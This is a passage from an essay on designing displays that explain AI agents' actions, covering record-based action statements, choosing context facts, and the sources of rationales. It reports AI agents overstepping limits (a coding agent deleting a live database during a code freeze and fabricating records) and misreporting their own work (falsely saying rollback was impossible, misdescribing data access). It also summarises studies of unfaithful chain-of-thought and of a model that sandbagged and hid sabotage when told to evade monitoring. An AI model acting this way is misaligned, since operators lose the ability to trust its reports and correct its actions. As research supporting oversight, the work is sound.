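An interface can show the same behaviour as one line or as hundreds. Myers and Gervasio note that decisions range from overarching policies to individual actions, and an AI agent on a computer may run dozens of commands to complete one request. Huang separates three levels: the task, which people authorise in ordinary language; the single operation, to which software permissions apply; and the outcome, where harm appears.

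Huang describes an AI coding tool at Amazon that engineers had authorised to help with coding. The tool autonomously deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The display texts below are invented examples of how differently an interface could have presented such an action.

| Grain | What the display might read | What the operator can check | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
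| Single commands | 47 lines, one of which deletes the environment | Exactly what ran, and in what order | The purpose, the combined effect, and the one line that matters |
| Step | "Deleting the environment and building a new one" | The method | The individual commands and the length of the interruption |
| Task | "Fixing the configuration problem" | Whether this was the job requested | The method, including the deletion |
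| Outcome | "Customers cannot use the service until the rebuild is finished" | Whether the result is acceptable | How the tool got there |

The lines for the task and the outcome are about equally short, but an engineer could read the task line without concern and would probably stop at the outcome line. Asking for approval of every command does not solve the problem either. Huang imagines a record of 47 approvals that does not show where the steps were leading, though each step may have looked reasonable to the person who approved it.

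A sensible default is to show each step with its outcome next to it and make the commands available on request. The software should never hide certain operations inside a summary, such as those that destroy data, send something to another person or break an instruction. If a task involved 46 harmless steps and one deletion, "Deleted one table; 46 other steps changed nothing" is a better summary than "Cleaned up the database (47 steps)" because it puts the deletion first and is hardly longer.

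Software can recognise an ordinary delete command by checking it against a list, but an agent may also write a script that deletes data indirectly. Measuring the effect is safer. If a table held 1,200 rows before a step and none after it, the display can report the loss whatever the command looked like. Measuring takes extra work and cannot cover effects outside the monitored systems.

### Why the action statement should come from records

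Relying on an AI agent's own description of its actions in the display is risky, though much easier than building a description from records, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a prototype with a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the live system. Huang reports that the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and fabricated about 4,000 user records. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

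Lemkin then needed to know whether he could get the data back. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, he was told that a rollback could not restore the database and that all its versions were gone. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes a passage, apparently from Replit's documentation, saying that a rollback also covers database changes. A display that took the recovery options from the platform's list of restore points, rather than from the agent, would probably have given him the right answer at once.

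Analytics India Magazine repeated the false answer as fact, reporting that there was no way to reverse the deletion and citing "the AI's own logs" as confirmation. It is unclear what those logs were, but they were wrong on this point, since the rollback worked. An agent's account of events can look much like a log, particularly when it includes technical detail, so an interface should label the two differently.

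The agent's confession was no more useful as evidence, because nobody can check a statement about panic. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting that it "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". An execution record would contain the command, the time, the database it ran on, the number of rows before and after, and the instructions in force. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced more practical remedies: automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

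Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer for a keyboard and sent the buyer Robb's home address, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, and left at 9:38. Robb was unavailable and knew nothing about the sale.

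Muse messaged Robb after all this. In the message, quoted in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address*, Muse gave the times and acknowledged that the automatic reply had made matters worse. Nothing in the reports suggests this part was false, so an agent's account can be accurate. But the message did not explain why Muse had gone ahead, and Robb insisted he had never approved the deal. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* concluded that only a log or an explanation from Meta could settle the question.

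Robb found much of the explanation in the records when he went through them with Meta's team, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Muse had offered him a one-time or permanent permission to message buyers automatically, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy controls but promised a clearer permission prompt, according to a later article in Mint.

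A useful statement for Robb would have appeared before the buyer set out and included the permission: "Accepted an offer for your keyboard and sent your address. Pickup tonight, 8 to 10 pm. Allowed by the permission you gave on Saturday: always send messages to buyers." (The wording and the day are invented.) Robb could have seen from this that Muse was treating permission to talk as permission to sell. A permission fits best under context because the action depended on it and the operator can look it up, although it doesn't explain why the system chose this action over another.

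Meta could also ask for approval closer to when an action takes effect. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta now does this when Muse buys things in the UK. Each purchase needs separate approval, even if the shopper has connected the store and saved a payment method.

The permission explained the action that surprised Robb, but Muse also made a clear mistake. The Los Angeles Times reports that Muse apparently offered a buyer another item for $100 less than Robb's minimum, and Meta acknowledged the error. Without records of the permission and the minimum price, the two actions would look much alike to Robb. News reports also disagree on the keyboard's price, which was CA$15 in the listing NDTV Profit describes and $600 in Mint's later article.

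Meta advertises an audit trail for Muse, so keeping records is evidently not enough. The permission was available somewhere, like the altimeter reading over Schiphol, but nothing connected it to the action it allowed.

### What a record can settle

In another case from the same month, a record contradicted an agent's account but was not enough to replace it fully. Muse suggested an article idea to the journalist Jason Aten that drew on his private text messages. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that, when Aten asked about the source, Muse answered that the Mac app could read incoming notifications and denied having access to his chat histories. Aten found on his Mac that Muse's synchronisation had reached row 187,462 of the messages database.

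Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that David Singleton of Meta conceded that Muse had misdescribed how it got the data. Meta denies unauthorised access and says the user must grant the app access to the whole disk and switch on a connector for messages. Aten denies granting that access. The software developer Manton Reece tested the claim on his own Mac and found that macOS blocked his program from the database without the disk permission. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) considers Muse's first explanation an invention, but adds that it is hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. The row number shows how far the synchronisation got, but the record would also need the permissions active at that moment to show how Muse reached the data.

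Winikoff proposes a "black box" modeled on a flight recorder. Each component of the system has its own black box, because components such as a route planner and a camera record different things. Separate explainer programs use the stored trace to answer questions. A complete trace could be very large, but Winikoff points to methods that store only key information and still let someone rewind the system to any moment.

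The record must also be protected from alteration, and Winikoff suggests using separate hardware or encryption. This matters more for an AI agent than for a car, since an agent with permission to write files may be able to write to its own log. The agent that deleted Lemkin's data could also create false data in the same system.

A language model can still write the sentence that appears on the screen. Each claim in it should link to an entry in the record, and the software should mark any claim without a link as unverified. If no record shows whether a deletion is reversible, the display should read "Recovery not checked", which would have been more informative than the answer Lemkin got.

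### Choosing a few facts from thousands

A self-driving car may store thousands of facts when it chooses a road, from its tyre pressure to the position of every nearby vehicle, but the context element has room for perhaps two or three. A good test for including a fact is whether changing it would have changed the action.

In the invented detour example, the accident passes this test because without it the usual road would take 20 minutes and the alternative 25. The car would still take the detour if the battery were at 70% instead of 80%, so the explanation can leave out the battery level. The test also shows that the car would take the alternative for any delay over 5 minutes, so a passenger who thinks the delay is closer to 10 minutes can see that the exact figure doesn't affect the choice.

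Which facts matter depends on how far the software changes each one. Almost any fact matters if the change is big enough. For example, a car with an empty battery would have to look for a charger. The software therefore needs a realistic alternative for each fact, such as its usual value or the value the operator probably has in mind.

Testing facts one at a time also fails when either of two facts would have been enough to cause the action. Suppose roadworks add 10 minutes to the usual road on top of the delay from the accident, so that it takes 45 minutes. It would take 30 minutes without the accident and 35 without the roadworks. The car would take the detour in either case, so the display shows neither fact. The software therefore has to test combinations too, and look for the smallest group of facts whose removal changes the action. With 1,000 facts, that means rerunning the decision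 1,000 times for single facts and another 499,500 times for pairs. The software also needs access to the component that made the decision, because a stored trace contains only the decision that actually happened.

### Collecting the conditions of a plan

Some systems choose their actions from plans with written conditions, and there the software can look the relevant facts up. Algorithm 2 of Wang and colleagues does this for the household robots whose surprising actions their first algorithm detects. Each plan has an event that sets it off, a context condition that must hold before the robot adopts it, and a body, which lists actions and smaller plans. A plan that the robot has adopted is an intention. Intentions are nested, so one that contains another is its parent. To explain an action *aᵢ*, the algorithm works as follows:

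1. Find the intention that *aᵢ* belongs to and follow its parents up to the top of the hierarchy.
2. Put the context conditions of these intentions into one set, Γ.
3. Go through the actions from *aᵢ* onwards and stop at the first one, *aₖ*, that makes a condition in Γ true or false.
4. Return Γ and the actions from *aᵢ* to *aₖ*. If no action affects Γ, return all the remaining actions in the plan.

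In the kitchen example, the robot has an intention to store a used cup and, as part of it, an intention to open the dishwasher if needed. If the condition of the first is that a used cup is on the table, and the condition of the second is that the dishwasher door is closed, Γ contains both facts. The surprising action is driving to the dishwasher, which changes neither fact. The next action, opening the door, makes "door closed" false, so the algorithm stops there. It returns two facts for the context element and two actions, from which the display can form the statement "Driving to the dishwasher to open it". The search also sets the level of detail, since driving to the dishwasher makes sense to the user only together with opening the door.

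The paper's prose is a better guide to implementing the algorithm than its printed formula. In the prose, the algorithm collects conditions from the action's own intention and that intention's parents, but the formula covers only the parents. In this example, the formula would omit the closed door and leave only the cup, which explains nothing about the dishwasher. It would return no facts for an intention at the top of the hierarchy, because that intention has no parents.

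Looking conditions up takes much less computation than rerunning decisions, but it finds a slightly different set of facts. A deep hierarchy may add conditions that are nearly always true, such as the robot being switched on. The lookup can also miss the fact the user most wants to know, here that the robot cannot open the door with its hands full. If the programmer expressed this only through the order of the actions, Γ will not contain it. A neural network that goes straight from camera images to steering has no written conditions to look up.

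Wang and colleagues did not test the explanations from Algorithm 2 on users. Their evidence comes from an earlier survey, in which participants preferred short explanations with the key contextual facts.

### Correcting the operator's model

Neither method accounts for what the operator already knows. Model reconciliation, an approach from automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions), starts from the difference between the facts in the system's model and what the operator believes.

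Call the system's model *M*ₛ and the operator's model *M*ₒ, and let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of a plan π according to model *M*. The system's plan has the lowest cost in *M*ₛ. The operator is surprised because some other plan has a lower cost in *M*ₒ. An explanation is a set *E* of corrections, each of which replaces one item in *M*ₒ with the system's version. The best explanation is the smallest *E* for which

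*C*(π, *M*ₒ + *E*) ≤ *C*(π′, *M*ₒ + *E*) for every alternative plan π′.

The explanation is the shortest list of corrections to the operator's beliefs after which the operator would have chosen the same plan. Suppose a passenger whose car takes a detour believes that the usual road takes 20 minutes and the alternative 25. The car has information that an accident has raised the usual road's time to 35 minutes and that a new road surface has cut the alternative's to 24. If the passenger learns only about the road surface, the usual road still seems faster, at 20 minutes against 24. Learning only about the accident is enough to make the alternative seem faster, at 25 minutes against 35, so the display can leave out the road surface.

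Winikoff describes a similar kind of answer, which tells the user about a precondition they seem not to know. This suits the dishwasher case well, because if the user doesn't know that the robot needs free hands to open the door, telling them makes the robot's order of actions look sensible. A search for differences can find this precondition even if no plan lists it.

However, the smallest explanation can be fragile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car has data on three delays: the accident adds 15 minutes to the usual road, slow traffic there adds another 4, and roadworks add 12 to the alternative.

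| What the passenger knows | Usual road | Alternative | Which looks faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the delays | 20 min | 25 min | Usual road |
| The accident | 35 min | 25 min | Alternative |
| The accident and the roadworks | 35 min | 37 min | Usual road |
| The accident and the slow traffic | 39 min | 25 min | Alternative |
| All three | 39 min | 37 min | Alternative |

The accident is still the smallest explanation, but a passenger who reads about it and then hears of the roadworks on the radio will conclude that the car made a mistake. Adding the slow traffic to the explanation prevents this, because the detour then looks right with or without the roadworks. The passenger would still believe that the detour saves 14 minutes, when it saves 2. A display that states the time saved therefore needs to include the accident, the slow traffic and the roadworks.

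The approach also requires a model of what the operator knows, which nobody can observe directly. Winikoff's design records what the operator already knows and uses that record to filter the answers. If the record is wrong, the filter may remove a fact the operator lacks, so the display should keep the omitted facts easy to access.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes the system's model is right and corrects only the operator's. When the system is wrong, the method will find the most efficient way to give the operator the same false belief.

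### Facts that were wrong, uncertain or out of date

The context element should present facts as what the system held to be true, and give the operator enough information to doubt them. Winikoff opens with a fictional example in which a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian and an investigator asks the system why it didn't stop. It answers that a car was close behind and that it could not perform another manoeuvre. The investigator questions the second part and eventually learns that the image software had not recognised the pedestrian as human, because packages hid part of the person's body. The system had therefore prioritised avoiding the cars around it.

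The car in this collision acted on false information. An interface that later looked up the scene in corrected data would show a pedestrian and make the car's behaviour look incomprehensible or malicious. The interface needs to show the entry from the moment of the decision ("obstacle ahead, not classified as human"), and any later correction should appear next to that entry rather than replace it.

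Each fact should also be shown with its source. Muse's automatic reply told the buyer that Robb was there, apparently without any information about where he was. If the interface had shown "Seller is at home" with "reply template" as its source, the lack of evidence would have been obvious. Muse later suggested that automatic replies should not claim he was home without confirmation. According to Analytics India Magazine, Replit's agent explained its deletion partly by saying it had seen an empty database. This too came from the agent's own account. A stored copy of the query and its result would show whether the database really appeared empty or the agent had misread something.

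The time matters because a fact can stop being true between when the system receives it and when it uses it. Suppose the report of the accident is 30 minutes old when the car chooses its route. The delay has since shrunk from 15 minutes to 5, so the two roads now take equally long. Adding "reported 30 minutes ago" to "Accident on Station Road" gives the passenger a reason to question the detour. The relevant time is when someone observed the accident. "Updated just now" would be misleading if the car had just downloaded the old report.

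Winikoff suggests including a level of confidence for uncertain facts, either as a number, such as roughly 75%, or in words. This helps only if the level is accurate, and a broken sensor may report a false value without indicating any uncertainty. When two sources disagree, as the altimeters over Schiphol apparently did, showing both readings, each with its source, can be more useful.

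## Giving the reason for the decision

Once the software has the action and the facts, it still needs a source for the rationale. The table lists four possible sources, each with an invented example of the sentences it might produce for the detour.

| Source | What goes in | What might come out | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own record | Goals, limits and the scores of the options it compared | "25 minutes instead of 35" | Another component made the final choice |
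| A separate model of the system | An expert's account, or logs of past situations and actions | "Delay on the usual road is over 5 minutes" | The model predicts the right action from the wrong condition |
| Human commentary | People's explanations of similar actions | "I turned off because the road ahead looked busy" | Nothing connects the sentence to the decision |
| A language model's own account | The request, the conversation and any records the model can read | Any of the above | The account omits what mattered or invents something that didn't |

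All of these sentences would look equally convincing on a screen.

### What a useful reason contains

A contrastive reason compares the chosen action with one the system rejected. When a car chooses a route, "25 minutes instead of 35" is more useful than "25 minutes" because it shows both the goal, a shorter trip, and how close the choice was. A small error in the traffic data might reverse the choice if the margin were one minute, but not if it were ten.

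Contrastive reasons are easy to confuse with counterfactual explanations, which change the facts rather than the action. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians. A counterfactual explanation is that the car would have kept going if nobody had been crossing, which identifies the circumstance that mattered. The contrastive reason gives the purpose of stopping, which is that the car would have hit someone if it had kept going.

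Gyevnar and colleagues tested which kinds of explanation people prefer. They showed 54 people short animated driving scenes and had them explain what a blue car did. In separate prompts, they asked why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and, in a counterfactual prompt, what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Another 382 people rated the 986 usable answers, and rated those to the counterfactual prompt slightly lower than the rest. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt it answered. Ratings were similar whether the writers thought they were explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one.

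Even when participants only had to describe the car's actions, 38% of their answers gave a purpose, using phrases such as "in order to" or "to let". A rationale for the detour could therefore start with the goal, for example "To arrive sooner (25 minutes instead of 35)."

Counterfactuals may work better for simpler systems. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment with an algorithm that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, such as how many drinks would have kept the person under the limit.

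However, the ratings measure how good an explanation seems, and the people who wrote the explanations had only watched a video. One wrote that the blue car wanted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe, and this explanation received an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. The car was an animation, so this reason could not have come from its decision process. A designer who chose rationales by ratings alone could end up with a display that shows admirable purposes the system never had.

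### Reading the reason from a planner

A planner is software that compares possible courses of action and picks one. If it saves the options and their scores, the display can take the reason for the choice from that record. The reflection unit in Myers and Gervasio's design has roughly this role.

The drone that enters a no-fly zone to avoid high winds shows what such a record can add. Suppose, using invented figures, that its planner gives each option 1 point per minute, 2 points for each 1% chance of losing the drone, and 25 points for entering a no-fly zone. It then picks the option with the lowest total.

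| Option | Time | Risk of loss | Zone penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly through the high wind | 10 | 40 (a 20% risk) | 0 | 50 |
| Cross the no-fly zone | 14 | 0 | 25 | 39 |
| Wait for the wind to drop | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The right reason to give depends on what the supervisor expected. Crossing the zone avoids the 20% risk of losing the drone by flying through the wind, but waiting would have been at least as safe and taken 31 minutes longer. The message "Entering no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds" would therefore mislead a supervisor who had expected the drone to wait, and who needs to know that the planner gave more weight to saving 31 minutes than to the no-fly order. The record also shows how to change the decision, because any zone penalty above 31 points would have made the drone wait.

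A reason taken from the planner's record can still be false. Another component may have made the final choice, for example a collision-avoidance system that steered the drone into the zone while the planner was still comparing routes. The planner may also have discarded an option early to save time, without scoring it. The display should mark such an option as "not considered" rather than "rejected", because a supervisor would take "rejected" to mean that the planner had found something wrong with it.

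The record also doesn't show why its numbers were chosen. Somebody set the 25-point penalty for a no-fly order, and the explanation can't include the reason unless that person wrote it down.

### Building a separate model of the system

Many systems, such as neural networks that map sensor readings directly to actions, don't keep a list of options. For these, engineers can build a second, simpler model of the system and take the reason from that.

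MIRIAM, a chat interface for autonomous underwater vehicles, explains a vehicle's behaviour using a model built from an expert's knowledge. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) had an expert watch videos of missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. They turned this commentary into a decision tree, a branching set of conditions that links each behaviour to its possible reasons. When an operator asks why the vehicle is doing something, the software checks the tree against the mission so far and finds the reasons that fit. It labels each reason as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%) confidence and puts it into a fixed sentence template.

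Suppose an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. It might be surfacing to get its position by GPS or moving to a safe depth of 5 metres. At first the interface lists both reasons with medium confidence. When more data has arrived, it gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. The interface can also explain why the vehicle is not doing something, such as taking a GPS fix when this is not allowed on its current journey.

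The tree contains what the expert believes about the vehicle, so a software update could make it wrong without anyone noticing. The expert came from the same group as the operators. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues see this as an advantage because the explanations should fit the operators' mental models. But a misunderstanding common among operators could end up in the tree for the same reason.

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) went on to test how many reasons to give and in how much detail. They split 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles into three groups of seven. Each group watched the same three missions with a different style of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had improved their understanding.

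| Style | What the vehicle was doing | How such vehicles work | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.57 | 5.05 | 77% |
| One reason, in detail | 5.19 | 4.81 | 68% |
| Several reasons, briefly | 6.14 | 5.57 | 72% |

Participants understood best when they were given several brief reasons, and only the differences in understanding were statistically significant. Giving one detailed reason probably worked badly because the most likely reason changed between two questions in one mission. Participants who had seen only one reason saw the explanation change, while the others had already seen both possibilities. When software has to infer the reason, showing the plausible alternatives therefore seems better than committing to one too early.

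The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Participants judged their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could predict the vehicle's behaviour. The reported statistics also look too large for 21 independent scores that overlap this much, so the analysis probably counted each person's three ratings as separate data points.

The brief style also left out the purpose of the GPS fix, which was to improve the quality of the survey data. Purposes were popular with Gyevnar and colleagues' participants, but the underwater specialists presumably knew why a vehicle takes a fix before a survey, so "doing a GPS fix" was enough to explain the spiral to them. Newcomers might need the longer version. In an earlier study of song recommendations, where participants needed no specialist knowledge, full detail worked best.

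### Learning the model from the system itself

Software can also learn a decision tree from the system's behaviour, a method called distillation. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) did this for marine vehicles in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*. Their software recorded conditions such as battery level, location and current objective, and the behaviour that followed, then learned which conditions predicted which behaviour. When a simulated vehicle switched to avoiding obstacles, the tree gave "obstacle found" as the reason. Gavriilidis and colleagues report that the tree captured the main switches correctly, but they give no accuracy figure and did not test the explanations on operators.

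Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, used a language model to put a distilled decision tree's conditions into ordinary sentences. Their simulated rescue team had an engineer who cleared rubble and a medic who treated victims. Some of the team's moves fitted two strategies: dealing with rubble or victims immediately, or exploring every room first. When the team was exploring first, the language model identified that strategy in 90% of 20 explanations if given the tree's conditions, but in none if given only a sample of past actions. Without the conditions, it described the rescuers as dealing with rubble or victims as soon as they found them, which human participants often assumed too.

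This is a serious problem for any display that uses a language model to guess the reason for an action. The model will tend to guess the obvious strategy, but an action surprises people when it doesn't fit that strategy. The model's explanations may therefore be wrong for the actions that set off a trigger, even if they are good for ordinary ones.

Distilled trees have a related weakness, because they learn least about rare situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tree correctly predicts 980 of a system's 1,000 decisions, and that 20 of the 1,000 would surprise an operator. If 10 of the tree's 20 errors are among the surprising decisions, it fails on half of the actions that most need explaining. The software can catch these errors by comparing the tree's prediction with the actual action, and withhold the reason when they differ. It can't catch cases where the tree predicts the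 right action from the wrong condition. For example, if a vehicle always slows down near obstacles, the tree might attribute a change of course to low speed instead of the obstacle.

Operators are unlikely to catch such errors themselves. Zhang and colleagues' model generated explanations from past actions, and half of them contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. These errors made no significant difference to which explanations participants found more helpful.

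### Learning reasons from human commentary

Another method is to imitate how people explain their actions. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, asked 60 people to play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The game paused after every move while the player explained the move aloud. The researchers used the resulting pairs of moves and explanations, more than 2,000 in all, to train a neural network to turn a game state and a move into a sentence explaining the move.

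Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that this method generates what a person might have said after making the same move, which doesn't necessarily reveal how the agent chose it. But the method is fast, and non-experts can follow its explanations.

They trained two versions. One used only the 7-by-7 square of cells around the frog and tended to generate short reasons about the next step. The other used the whole board and generated longer reasons that mentioned later moves. For a move to the right, the first version's reason was that there were cars to the left and in front. The second version's reason was that a central position would leave more time to react to cars from either side.

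In the first user study, 128 people watched videos of five moves and rated three explanations for each: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' commentary, and one the researchers had chosen as the best human explanation. Explanations from both versions of the network scored well above the random ones for confidence, human-likeness, justification and understandability, but below the best human ones. The random explanations were easy to beat, since many of them described a different situation.

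The second study asked 65 people to compare the two versions. Forty-five said they would want the detailed style from a companion robot that had done something unexpected but not wrong, and 18 chose the short one. The result was similar for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17), but participants gave different reasons. After a mistake they wanted to find and fix the problem, while after an unexpected action they wanted to understand how the robot saw the situation.

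These preferences are hard to apply to a real display. Participants only imagined a surprising robot, and the moves in the videos came from human players, so the study couldn't test whether the reasons were faithful to a machine's decisions. The detailed style could also be less faithful in practice. Ehsan and colleagues found that a game-playing agent did well with only a limited view of the board. If the network that explains the agent's moves takes the whole board as input, its explanation could mention a log that was outside the agent's view.

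One participant liked the detailed style because knowing the agent's plans would help them catch mistakes early. But the sentences came from what other people had said in similar positions, not from the agent's plans, so the participant might have been checking a plan that didn't exist.

The preference for detail also differs from what the underwater specialists wanted. The two studies varied detail in different ways, and the Frogger participants were laypeople with no other task, so neither result establishes a general rule about length.

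### Asking a language model why it acted

When someone asks an AI agent built on a language model why it did something, it can write an answer from the request, the conversation so far and any records it can read. These sources may not include the computation that selected the action, so the answer may be a reconstruction.

Researchers often test this by planting a misleading hint in a question. For example, they might mention that a professor favours B when the correct answer is C. If the model then picks B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the professor.

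*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) applies this test to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working (a chain of thought) before they answer. The models followed the hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 11.8% of these, they mentioned the hint in neither the working nor the answer. More often, they mentioned it in the working but not in the answer, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases.

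Some models almost always leave the hint out of their final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its working and in none of its answers. The exact rates depend on the judge, though. In the same study, one automated judge rated the models faithful 69.7% of the time and another 82.6%. Even so, a display that used only the model's final explanation would often omit a reason the model had already written down.

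A model's later account of a decision can also leave out reasons that were in its working. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a made-up reason into a model's working, such as that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. They then checked whether the model would disclose this influence and concluded, as the title says, that models won't. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a test closer to an agent's work. Researchers gave four leading models tools that were irrelevant to their task and varied only the tools' descriptions. The models' reports about their own state shifted with the wording.

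*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint is not necessarily unfaithful, because it may be incomplete rather than false. With more attempts at the same question, mentions of some hints became steadily more common, which suggests that the hint was shaping the reasoning even when the model left it out. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but an incomplete explanation can still mislead an operator. If the professor's opinion decided the answer, an explanation that omits it leads the operator to check the wrong thing.

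### Whether the reason predicts the next action

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a more practical test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and recorded each answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer to a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

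gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of prediction errors. For example, a hypothetical rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% would remove 9 of the 30 errors in every 100 predictions, or 30%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This is some evidence that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks, and it supports including the model's own account in a display rather than a second model's guess.

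However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle applied equally to both versions, so it can't fully explain the difference.

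A designer can run the same check on an agent by changing the situation without affecting the stated reason and seeing whether the action stays the same. A single change of action isn't conclusive, because the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The designer has to run each version several times, so the check is better suited to testing before release than to explaining an action within seconds.

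Newer models may also be harder to check by reading their reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its chain of thought was less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes hide sabotage. The model card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

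OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to hide things, so it may not apply to an ordinary purchase or file deletion. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But OpenAI still concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought, and a designer who plans to copy the chain of thought into the rationale window has the same problem.

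### When there is no recorded reason

In November 2026, an AI agent put 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18, in a grocery cart for the investor Matt Smith, who then checked out. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when Smith asked why, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining why it had chosen four cartons. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith answered that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent concluded that it had added them without any reason.

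The first answer was the most useful because Smith could rely on it without believing a guess. The explanation about the photo was plausible but didn't fit the list. The final answer went too far in the other direction, since something must have led to the eggs even if nobody recorded it.

When the record contains no reason, the rationale window should read "No recorded reason", and the software should not prompt the model to supply one. For Smith's order, the whole display might have read: "Added 4 cartons of eggs (72 eggs). Eggs are not on your list. No recorded reason." Smith could then have removed the eggs before paying. If he wanted the agent's explanation, the interface could offer it separately, labelled as a guess and placed next to the photo of the list.

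The label also helps the operator judge the action. A missing reason for a car's detour might only mean that the logging failed, but an unexplained item in a shopping cart is a good reason not to pay yet. The software could therefore hold any purchase, deletion or message to another person until the action has a recorded reason or the operator approves it without one.

This gives engineers an incentive to make agents record a reason before each of these actions. A note written beforehand can't be an excuse for a bad result, and the software can check it against the facts. "Eggs: on the shopping list" would have failed that check. The note may still be unfaithful, for the reasons the hint tests reveal, so the display should label it "Reason the agent gave before acting" rather than present it as the cause of the action.

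*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that prompting a model to explain itself can influence what it decides, so asking for the note may also change the decision. Although this would be a flaw in a scientific test, it might be welcome in a grocery order if having to justify four cartons of eggs leads the agent to check the list again.

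## Arranging and timing the display

A designer has to decide how much of the action, the facts and the reason to show at once, in what order and when, and how the operator can respond. The right choices depend on how much time the operator has. A passenger with half an hour can read three panels about a detour, but a driver who has to take the wheel within seconds can take in only a few words.

### Panels, one sentence or layers

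With some invented details, separate panels for the detour might read:

- Action: Taking Mill Lane instead of Station Road.
- Context: Accident on Station Road adds 15 minutes. Reported 4 minutes ago.
- Rationale: Fastest route: 25 minutes instead of 35.

The display could combine the action, context and rationale in one sentence, such as "Taking Mill Lane instead of Station Road, where an accident adds 15 minutes, because Mill Lane is now 10 minutes faster."

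A layered display might open with "Taking Mill Lane: accident on Station Road" and a "Why?" button. Pressing it would show "Fastest route: 25 minutes instead of 35", and pressing a second "Why?" button would show "Accident adds 15 minutes. Reported 4 minutes ago."

The reading times in the table are estimates, based on an ordinary silent reading speed of about four words a second. An operator with other work to do will probably take longer.

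| Layout | Shown at first | Time to read | How easy the facts are to check | What the first line alone gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 28 words | 7 seconds | Easy, because the delay and the age of the report have a fixed place | The action |
| One sentence | 20 words | 5 seconds | Harder, because the age of the report and the two journey times are missing | The action, and perhaps the accident if the line is long enough |
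| Layers | 8 words | 2 seconds | Easy after two presses, impossible before | The action and the main fact |

A single sentence is the fastest way to present the action, its context and its rationale, but it gets clumsy once the designer adds the details an operator needs for checking. Separate panels take longer to read in full, but an operator who already knows that the car is set to save time can skip the rationale and read about the accident.

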